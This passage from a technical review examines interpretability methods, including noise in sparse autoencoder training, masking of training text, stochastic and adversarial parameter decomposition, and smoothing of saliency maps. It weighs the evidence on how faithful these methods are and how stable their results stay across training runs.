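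Noise may not be necessary for that purpose. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Aligned Training* that a rule without randomness gives much better cross-seed stability. An SAE uses one direction to detect a feature and another to write it back into the reconstruction, and the rule fixes the inner product of the two at 1.

Baker and Li propose moving the noise into the selection of features and leaving the strengths of the selected features alone. Training would then adjust each feature's probability of selection, which changes smoothly. In the four-feature example, B outranks C in about 51% of draws at σ = 0.2, so training would treat the two as nearly interchangeable, whereas ordinary top-k selection treats C as absent.

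Selection can also be made smooth without noise. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) give every feature a weight between 0 and 1 during training, and the weights add up to the desired number of active features. They found that the model could encode information in features with tiny weights, so they return to a hard selection before training ends.

### Masking words in the training text

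Noise can also be added to the text used to train an SAE. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replace each token with an ellipsis with probability 0.3, run the language model on the altered text, and train the SAE on the resulting activations. This method leaves the language model unchanged and adds no noise to the SAE's codes, so it avoids unstable selection.

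Training with noise is mainly meant to reduce feature absorption. A dictionary may have one feature for words that begin with L and another for the name Lily. Both apply to "Lily", but training favors using one feature over two. The Lily feature therefore comes to encode the first letter as well, and the L feature does not activate on "Lily". The reconstruction is still accurate, but someone who relied on the L feature would wrongly conclude that the network had not represented the word's first letter.

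Narayanaswamy and colleagues argue that masking breaks up the co-occurrence patterns that make absorption advantageous. They tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 4,096 features. The table gives the change due to masking in percentage points, with positive numbers for improvements. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept from a few of the SAE's features.

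| Model | Measure | 20 active features | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Absence of absorption | +2.4 | +1.8 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| | Variance explained | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| | Sparse probing | +2.1 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Absence of absorption | +3.8 | +1.4 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| | Variance explained | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| | Sparse probing | −0.3 | +4.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

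Absorption fell in six of the eight cases, most clearly in the sparsest dictionaries. It rose for Gemma with 80 or 160 active features, where it had been about 1% without masking. Sparse probing improved in only half the cases, so the paper's claim of consistent gains is too strong. Masking reduced explained variance slightly at the chosen rate and more at higher rates. For Pythia with 20 active features, masking half the tokens lowered explained variance from 72.2% to 69.5%, while the absorption score kept improving.

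Masking also helped classifiers built on SAE features when the test data differed from the training data. With 20 active features, their average score over eight datasets rose by 1.5% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma. Classifiers trained directly on the models' activations still did better.

The proposed mechanism does not fully explain the lower absorption. The usual absorption test uses the first letters of words. Masking "Lily" removes the name and its first letter together, so the two never occur apart in the masked text. Masking the words around it changes only the context. The method also differs from denoising, in which a model recovers clean data from a noisy version. Here the SAE reconstructs the activations that the masked text produced, so its loss does not reward it for ignoring the masks.

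Chance could account for some of the gains. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, without error bars. Chanin ran the standard benchmarks five times on an unchanged SAE and calculated how far two single scores must differ before the difference is reliable. For sparse probing, the threshold was 3.5 percentage points with one feature and 1.2 with five. Gains of 2 points are close to these thresholds, which are only a rough guide because they come from a different SAE and don't include the variation between training runs. Chanin did not examine the absorption score.

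Both models in the masking study used a Matryoshka SAE, a design that already reduces absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains nested dictionaries in which, for example, the first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activations on their own. The early features must therefore be general, and the smaller dictionary reconstructs worse if later features fire in their place. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and an average of 40 active, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE that selects features across a batch. Explained variance fell only from 72% to 70%.

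One version of this method draws the sizes of the nested dictionaries at random for each batch, like dropout that always removes the later features. In a small artificial test with known features, this version recovered general features that an ordinary SAE had absorbed. But on Gemma, Bussmann and colleagues got slightly better results with fixed sizes, so the benefit seems to come from the nesting rather than the randomness.

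## Random ablation as a test of a decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It uses random numbers to test whether the parts it labels unimportant for an input really are, rather than averaging over random draws to get a cleaner result, so their purpose differs from that in the noisy dictionaries. Each draw ablates (removes) a random amount of every part labeled unimportant. If the labels are right, the output should stay the same. Unlike dropout, this method leaves the network fixed and trains only the decomposition.

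### How the method works

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduce a method called SPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c·V_cᵀ

A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations point along the direction V_c and outputs U_c scaled by that amount. With V_c = (1, 0) and U_c = (0, 2), for example, the activations (3, 5) produce the output (0, 6). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can separate more mechanisms than a layer has dimensions.

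For each input x, small auxiliary networks predict the causal importance g_c(x) of every subcomponent, a number between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c, with r_c drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

The mask is therefore uniformly distributed between g_c and 1. An importance of 1 leaves the subcomponent intact, 0.6 lets the mask remove up to 40% of it, and 0 lets the mask remove any amount. The masked subcomponents replace the original weights, and the network runs again on the same input.

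Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importances together. It penalises differences between the masked and original outputs, both when every matrix is masked at once and when one matrix is masked at a time. Another penalty makes the unmasked subcomponents add up to the original weights. The last penalty, proportional to the sum of |g_c|ᵖ, pushes the importances towards zero. Without it, setting every importance to 1 would pass the test trivially. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random set of masks per training step was enough, since training takes many steps.

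### Components that cancel

A simpler test would set every mask equal to its importance, so that everything called unimportant disappears at once. Two components that cancel each other can pass this test. Suppose a network's output for some input is 3, with component A adding 5 to it and component B subtracting 5. If both have an importance of 0, the output is 3 + 5·(m_A − m_B):

| Mask on A | Mask on B | Output |
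|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 (the original) |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The simpler test uses only the second row, so both zero importances pass it. With random masks, the typical error is about 2, and only 4% of draws give an output within 0.1 of the correct one. Training can remove this error by raising both importances to 1, or by changing the components so that they no longer cancel. Someone who edited the network by removing only A, because its importance is zero, would change the output from 3 to −2.

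### Recovering known mechanisms

SPD's predecessor, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), used a test without randomness. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) estimated each component's importance from gradients, completely removed all but the highest-scoring components, and trained those to reproduce the output.

Researchers tested both methods on toy networks whose mechanisms they could work out in advance. One network compresses 5 inputs, few of them active at a time, into 2 hidden numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Each input uses only its own column of the weight matrix, so the columns are the expected mechanisms. A larger version compresses 40 inputs into 10 numbers. The table gives the average cosine similarity between each true column and its best match, and the length of that match relative to the true column. Both values are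 1 for a perfect match.

| Toy network | Direction, APD | Direction, SPD | Relative length, APD | Relative length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden numbers | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden numbers | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

APD found the right directions but made its components 7% to 11% too short. When the model had an extra layer that copied the hidden activations unchanged, APD failed, while SPD still recovered the columns almost perfectly.

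A harder network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. APD and SPD both found one component per function in the matrix that feeds the neurons. Braun and colleagues removed half of APD's components at random, sparing those needed for the active inputs. The output usually changed little, but some components also carried part of a second function, and removing them caused larger errors whenever that function was active. SPD's importances did not have this problem.

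The methods gave different decompositions of the matrix that carries the neurons' results back. APD split it into about 100 components, one per function, and SPD split it into 50 pieces that were nearly always active together, which suggests a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's decomposition is right, but they were unsure of the correct answer before running SPD, so this result is weaker evidence than the recovered columns.

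SPD also handled a version spread over three layers, which had been too difficult for APD, although its results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed. The penalty on importance needed some tuning. When it was too small, several subcomponents became active for one function, and when it was too large, the importances fell well below 1 and the output errors grew.

These results don't isolate the benefit of random masks. SPD also replaced the gradient estimates with learned importances, no longer required researchers to choose the number of active components, and dropped a penalty that probably caused much of the shrinkage. Running SPD with fixed masks on the same networks would be a fairer comparison.

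*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer that finds an earlier marker in a sequence and copies the token after it. SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit, with one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth. The output matched the original almost exactly, but the attention patterns in the first layer differed noticeably. This difference may be harmless, since most of those patterns do not affect the answer, but a test that compares only final outputs would miss it.

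Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences about athletes. So little data leaves most of the weights unused, and training can build a new, smaller circuit out of the spare components instead of describing the original one. To discourage this, they masked a random subset of the layers at each step, so that the masked layers had to work alongside original ones.

### What random masks miss

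Random masks rarely come close to the worst case when there are many subcomponents. Suppose 10,000 subcomponents have an importance of 0, and half of them add 0.01 each to the output while the other half subtract 0.01 each. Their contributions cancel in the original network. Independent random masks produce a typical error of 0.29, and even the worst of a million draws would probably be off by only about 1.4. But removing only the 5,000 that subtract raises the output by 50. For n such subcomponents, the worst case is √(3n) times the typical error, so the gap grows with the size of the decomposition.

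Independent masks also rarely remove nearly all the unimportant parts at once, so they are unlikely to reveal a problem that appears only then. The masks average one half, and the chance that even ten of them all fall below 0.1 is one in ten billion.

Both gaps mattered in a language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a decomposition with only random masks, then searched for the most damaging masks that its importances allowed. They found some that made the outputs worse than random guessing.

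### Adding an adversary

VPD (adVersarial Parameter Decomposition) keeps SPD's range of masks from g to 1 and its uniform random draws. It adds a second set of masks, which an optimiser adjusts within the same range to make the output as wrong as possible. The two sets have equal weight in training. The random masks keep training from stalling early and from lowering average accuracy to improve the worst case.

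VPD also treats the difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents as an extra component with an importance of zero. The parts then add up exactly to the original weights, and the leftover part has to be removable like any other unimportant part. A single transformer with access to activations from every layer predicts all the importances. A penalty on subcomponents that are important too often helps split those that combine unrelated functions during training.

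Bushnaq and colleagues call a decomposition mechanistically faithful if every set of components that includes the causally important ones is sufficient to compute the network's output. They justify this strict definition with the example of a lookup table. It has one component for each training input, with weights chosen so that the component alone gives the right output for that input, and the component is labeled unimportant for all other inputs. One more component makes the total equal the original weights. On all the training data, this decomposition passes the simpler test of keeping only the important components, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

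For a network with a single weight, f(x) = 2x, and 100 training inputs, each entry in the table could be a weight of 2. The entries would sum to 200, so the extra component would be −198 to bring the total back to 2. With only the important component switched on, the weight is always exactly 2. With random masks on the other 100 components, the weight is typically wrong by about 57, so the decomposition fails the test.

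Requiring the output to stay nearly the same under every possible mask would be too strict. Networks seem to store many mechanisms in overlapping directions, and the idle ones add a little interference. In the example with 10,000 subcomponents, the small contributions might be such interference, with signs that vary between inputs. An adversary that chose new masks for each input could always make the interference add up to a large error. VPD's evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same random numbers r for a whole batch of inputs, so it is more likely to find flaws that recur across inputs.

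### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices and found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were important for any one token. The table shows the model's prediction loss with different masks, and how much of the original training compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The masked versions omit the leftover component.

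| Weights | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, unmasked | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |

Removing every subcomponent with zero importance raises the loss by 0.23, nearly twice as much as random masks, which leave about half of each one in place. Together, these subcomponents therefore still contribute somewhat to the model's performance. Bushnaq and colleagues could have made the last two rows look almost perfect by training on those masks directly, but they warn that this would not have shown that the decomposition captured more of the model's computation.

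The adversarial results are weaker. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the divergence between the masked and original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so by 160 steps the masked model does worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues say they want more robustness than this but do not know how much is necessary. They suggest considering which removals people are likely to perform in practice.

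A comparison with transcoders gives better evidence of faithfulness. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that replaces a feed-forward layer by predicting its output from its input. The researchers trained transcoders on the model's final output, as VPD does, and replaced all four feed-forward layers at once. During training, each replacement received either the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. When tested on the kind of input they were trained on, the best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 with original activations and by 0.32 with activations containing errors. When tested on the other kind, the increase was between 1.6 and 3.5. VPD raised the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 on both kinds of input.

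The transcoders had apparently learned to work around a particular pattern of errors instead of copying each layer's computation. VPD's masks probably help it avoid this by exposing each subcomponent to many combinations of intact and damaged parts. But VPD also keeps the original architecture and weights, which would make it more stable even without the masks.

VPD also did not split its subcomponents into narrower ones when given more capacity. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

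The subcomponents varied a lot between random seeds. When each subcomponent was compared with its best match in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions written to and 0.52 for the directions read from, up from about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was only 0.28, because the similarity of two of these matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions. Transcoders trained on the final output scored 0.35 to 0.44, while those trained the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, scored 0.61 to 0.81.

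### Duplicate mechanisms

Masks can show that the important components are sufficient, but not that they are the only ones contributing to the answer. Suppose a network has redundant components A and B, either of which is enough for the right answer. A decomposition can assign A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. Every permitted mask then leaves A intact, so the answer stays right whatever happens to B, and even an unlimited adversary cannot find a fault. The penalty on importance favours this incomplete description.

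Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tested this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* with a small transformer that copies a number. They randomly dropped whole attention layers during training, so each of the model's two layers learned to do the copying alone. Their decomposition missed many of the duplicate subcomponents.

They also looked for hidden duplicates in language models by comparing the effect of removing a subcomponent from the full model with the effect when only the important parts were present. If removal does almost no damage in the full model but clear damage in the reduced one, something outside the description is probably compensating. They found preliminary evidence of such duplicates in a decomposition of how a model processes CSS, the language for styling web pages. The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, because the compensation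 must be nearly complete.

### Edits that training did not rehearse

Passing a test that was part of training is weaker evidence than predicting the result of a new intervention. Vigouroux and Sharkey's method decomposes only the mechanisms needed for chosen inputs and leaves the rest of each matrix in one large component. They applied it to a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They picked two pairs of subcomponents, each with one subcomponent specific to the numpy prompt and one specific to the pandas prompt, and swapped the directions that the two write to. The model then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. Training had rewarded correct outputs after removal but never after a swap, so this is good evidence that the subcomponents describe real connections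 in the model, although it covers only two short memorised phrases.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried a similar edit with VPD, changing one subcomponent so that their model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. They had chosen the task because a few subcomponents seemed to be devoted to it.

VPD did poorly in an outside test on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model four texts that activated a component and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The success rates were 37%, 20% and 22% for VPD, compared with 57% to 68% for their own method. Removing the VPD components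 that seemed to affect a chosen feature most had an effect no more specific to that feature than removing random components.

Cao and colleagues attribute this partly to the matrix's distance from the final output, which provides most of VPD's training signal. Adding a penalty on errors at the matrix raised the interpretability scores, but only to 43%, 25% and 24%. VPD also needs careful tuning, and the developers of a rival method may not have shown it at its best. Even so, the poor removal results are a serious problem, because VPD is supposed to find parts that people can remove with predictable effects.

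## Whether agreement between training runs shows faithfulness

VPD's subcomponents varied a lot between random seeds, and it is unclear how much this counts against them. Researchers often put more trust in an explanation that reappears after retraining. On one view of smoothing, the fluctuations in a map are error, so removing them should make the maps from different runs more alike. On the other view, the fluctuations are part of what a network computes, so correct maps should differ wherever the networks differ.

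Suppose two features, x₂ and x₃, always have equal values in the training data. One network learns x₁ + 2x₂ and another learns x₁ + 2x₃. They make identical predictions on such data, but their gradients are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.2. A method that returned (1, 0, 0) for both networks would be perfectly stable across seeds. It would correctly identify the networks' shared dependence on x₁, but it would omit the feature with the largest effect in each.

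### Pairs of networks trained on different images

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia ask how much a map depends on the training data. Their stability error measures how far the map can change, in the worst case, when one of the n training examples is different. They prove upper bounds on this error for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights a few examples at a time. Smoothing multiplies the bound for the raw gradient by

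(K/σ)^(1/(1 + βc))

where K depends on the size of the network's weights, β on how sharply the training loss curves, and c on the learning rate. Ye and Farnia describe this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but the exponent is smaller than 1. If βc is 1, doubling σ lowers the bound by only 29%. They also describe the factor as smaller than 1, which is true only if σ exceeds K. And a lower upper bound does not prove a lower error, so their experiments are the better evidence.

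The researchers trained two ResNet50 classifiers on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the two networks' maps of the same test images. The smoothed maps used 15% noise and 100 samples. They also compared ready-made networks with different architectures, including the transformer Swin-T and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark and is 1 for identical maps. Top-pixel overlap is the number of pixels that rank among the 500 highest-scoring in both maps, divided by the number that do so in at least one.

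| Networks | Map | Structural similarity, unsmoothed | Smoothed | Top-pixel overlap, unsmoothed | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, different images | Raw gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet50s, different images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Raw gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

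An overlap of 0.061 means the two maps share about 57 of their top 500 pixels, and 0.122 means they share about 109. Two random sets of 500 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share about 5. Smoothing nearly doubled the number of shared pixels, but almost four fifths of the top pixels still differed.

The two scores can also move in opposite directions. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, and smoothing lowered the map's structural similarity while raising its top-pixel overlap. Ye and Farnia attribute the high similarity of the unsmoothed maps to their block-like patterns. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studied networks that judge the authenticity of images, and found an average correlation of about 0.85 between LIME maps across 10 training runs of one architecture. Coarseness may also contribute to this result,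 because LIME usually scores whole patches of an image, which leaves less fine detail that could differ between runs.

Blurring the maps can raise agreement for the same reason. Suppose each pixel's score is the sum of a value both maps share and an independent part of equal variance. The maps then have a correlation of 0.5. If the shared value is constant over small neighbourhoods, averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours raises the correlation to 0.9. A rise from 0.163 to 0.227 is therefore weak evidence that SmoothGrad reveals something about the networks that a blur would not.

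Ye and Farnia also found that smoothing reduces what they call fidelity, which again means closeness to the raw gradient. They prove that the distance between the smoothed and raw maps is at most proportional to σ√m, where m is the number of input values. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance grew steadily with σ. The trade-off they report is therefore between resembling another network's map and resembling the same network's raw gradient. Tan and Tian proved a similar trade-off for changes to the input.

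### Explaining the data or the network

Ye and Farnia recommend choosing the noise level according to the purpose of the map. Someone debugging a misclassification needs to know what this particular network did, including its peculiarities, so fidelity should come first. Stability matters more for someone using a network to discover a pattern in the world, such as signs of anaemia in retinal photographs, because they want results that do not depend on one training run.

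Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, take the second purpose further. They treat the classifier as an auxiliary tool for studying the data, and count any effect of its random starting weights as noise. They trained 30 ResNet18 networks on ImageNette, with validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the raw gradient at every pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the overall size of the mean divided by that of the standard deviation, was 0.59. Across the datasets they tested, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, so the part that varied between runs was about twice as large as the part they shared.

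Both the starting weights and the random order of training examples contributed to the differences between maps. In a separate comparison, giving all the networks the same starting weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, and the highlighted areas still shifted from one network to another. For a photograph of a golf ball, which the researchers chose for its variability, one network's map barely overlapped the mean map.

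The proposed remedy is to train tens of networks and average their maps. If the variation between runs is independent, averaging 25 networks raises a ratio of 0.59 to about 3. As with NoiseGrad, the averaged gradients describe the networks' average output exactly but describe any one network poorly. At a ratio r, the mean map has a typical cosine similarity of r/√(1 + r²) with an individual network's map, which is 0.51 for r = 0.59. About three quarters of the individual map's squared length is then perpendicular to the mean map.

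Averaging over networks removes variation that averaging over inputs leaves in place. SmoothGrad averages over inputs, so it can remove a difference between two networks only if that difference also fluctuates between nearby inputs. For the linear network x₁ + 2x₂, SmoothGrad returns (1, 2, 0) at any noise level. Averaging over the two networks returns (1, 1, 1), which is neither network's gradient. Woerl and colleagues found that maps from SmoothGrad, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM could differ between training runs in ways that would change their interpretation.

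Changing only the seed can change more than the details of a network's maps. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) describes vision transformers trained several times on data from the same distribution. In one configuration, three seeds produced three different outcomes, which the paper calls aligned explainability, inverted explainability and unexplainability. Averaging the maps of those three networks would hide this difference, which an auditor of any one of them would need to know about.

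Agreement between networks can mislead scientists too. Suppose a hospital prints a small mark on the scans of patients it already suspects are ill. Every network may learn to rely on the mark, and accurate maps of those networks would highlight it. The maps would be stable and faithful, but scientists would learn nothing about the disease from them.

### One network, many dictionaries

If two SAEs trained on the same network contain different features, they cannot both be complete lists of the features the network uses. Disagreement is therefore more troubling for SAEs than for maps, although either SAE may still be a useful description of the network.

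Paulo and Belrose match the features of two dictionaries twice, once by the directions used to detect features and once by the directions used to write them back. They count a feature as shared if it has the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Even among nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

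The unshared features were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A written description of this feature scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it would activate, while its closest match in the other dictionary had an unrelated meaning. A feature that fails to recur may therefore describe something real that other runs missed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete inventory.

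They also found that smaller dictionaries agreed more. If noise during training leaves a dictionary with fewer working features, that alone may make it more stable across seeds. A fair comparison would match the number of working features, the number active at a time and the amount of training, since all three affect the overlap.

### Different features, same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the disagreement: different dictionaries may cover the same region of the activation space but divide it into different features. Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The largest cosine similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no feature counts as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and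 both reconstruct the activations (1, 1, 1) perfectly from three features of strength 1.

Researchers trained 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each with a dictionary of 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features lay in a region with fewer effective dimensions, and this region was closely matched across runs. In an artificial model with known features in such a region, SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features.

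Removing unstable features also damaged the network's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features, compared with 11% of stable ones. Stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

This supports the hope that training noise could filter out accidental features, but it also shows how a noise method could get a good stability score too easily. Noise in the codes, as in variational SAEs, tends to erase weak and rare features first, so average recurrence would rise even if those features accurately described rare patterns. Gerasimov and colleagues raised stability without noise by collecting features from many runs, keeping those most likely to recur and briefly training a new dictionary from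 them. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, but further training moved some of its features towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions helped with reconstruction.

### Good reconstruction without the same features

If several dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well, two runs can both achieve good reconstruction without finding the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million tokens, but only 17% of the features were shared. The share was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

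They also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data approaches the same features as one trained on all of it, given enough data. The conditions include that training gets close to the best solution, and that all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order. If both of the three-dimensional dictionaries achieve the lowest possible loss on the data, they violate the second condition, and no amount of data would make the runs agree.

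Some of the agreement in this study may come from shared starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. Since the order of features is arbitrary and each dictionary has many thousands of them, matching numbers would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights.

### Stability produced by a shared starting point

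Archetypal SAEs show how much a shared starting point can affect agreement between runs. Fel and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as a more stable kind of dictionary. Each feature direction must be a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the activations, with a small allowance for deviation. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every archetypal run in the original comparison started with its directions at the same cluster centres, while the ordinary SAEs started from different random directions. The archetypal dictionaries therefore agreed perfectly before training began.

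To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung initialised ordinary SAEs with the same cluster centres. They measured the distance between two dictionaries by finding the best one-to-one matching of their features, then averaging 1 minus the cosine similarity over the matched pairs.

| Dictionary | Distance, image model | Variance explained | Distance, language model | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
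| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

Ordinary SAEs with a shared start agreed more than archetypal ones and reconstructed the activations better, so the archetypal constraint was not the source of the stability. In another experiment on the language model, both types started from different random directions. After 50 million tokens, the distance fell to about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs but only from 0.88 to 0.35 for archetypal ones. The experiments used untuned settings and covered one class of photographs and one layer of a small language model, so the constraint might help elsewhere.

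Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs with different starting points move towards the same solution. Only stabilization suggests that the data determine the features. For example, two untrained dictionaries with the same starting directions agree perfectly without having learned anything from the data, much as a constant map gives the same output for every input.

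Anyone who claims that noise improves stability across seeds should therefore start each run from different weights, draw its noise independently, and show how the distance between runs changes during training. Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training method, which uses no noise, is a useful comparison. With independent starts on Gemma-2-2B, its dictionaries were closer to each other than ordinary dictionaries were throughout training, and the gap appeared early.

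The order of the training data also matters. Paulo and Belrose changed the starting weights but kept the data in the same order, while the archetypal experiments did the reverse. Cross-seed stability figures from different studies may therefore measure different things.

### Crowded directions and inflated similarity

Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which features would recur. On Pythia-70M, with 64 active features and a billion training tokens, 64% of the features recurred in both of two other runs. Given one stable and one unstable feature, six simple statistics, such as how often and how strongly a feature activates, ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time.

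The best single predictor of stability was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It ranked the stable feature higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be more stable, because it seemed that every run would have to find them.

Crowding might have made a chance match easier, since both measures use the angles between directions. The researchers tested this by rotating the other dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted matches no better than chance. They also found that the median correlation between activations was 0.90 for matched features and at most 0.03 for the next-best candidates, so the matches were not arbitrary directions from a shared region. Gerasimov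 and colleagues' account concerns features that fail to recur, so these results do not contradict it.

Similarity scores can also be inflated when all directions share a common component. Brzozowski and Chung found that the cluster centres in their language model had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 because the activations had a large common average. Subtracting that average reduced the similarity to almost zero. If every direction in two dictionaries has a common component of that size, two features reach the 0.7 threshold when the rest of their directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.53. A noise method that pushed all features towards the average activation would therefore look more stable, so researchers should subtract the average and check that matched features activate on the same inputs.

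Lim and colleagues also note that all their runs used the same data order, which probably made matches easier to find, and that activating on the same inputs does not show that two features play the same causal role in the network.

### Important features that fail to recur

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the most important features recur across training runs. They ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

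The cause was a few extremely large activations, which put 97% of GPT-2's variance along a single direction. An ordinary top-k SAE can reconstruct that direction in many ways. For example, one feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 10 can reconstruct the activation vector (10, 0, 0). Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with strength 8.3, can also reconstruct it, because their second components cancel. Another run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which have a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with each feature in the first pair.

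Removing one feature from such a pair leaves (5, −6.7, 0) or (5, 6.7, 0), which adds a large error in a direction where the true value is zero. Delisle and Tan tested whether this happens in practice by removing only the sideways part of each important feature. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. Removing the feature changes the network's output mostly because it breaks a cancellation that the dictionary created. VPD's random masks are meant to expose components that cancel like this.

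These features make up only about 1% of the dictionary, so the result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features usually matter more. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence across all features. The problem is concentrated at the top of the ranking, where researchers usually look first.

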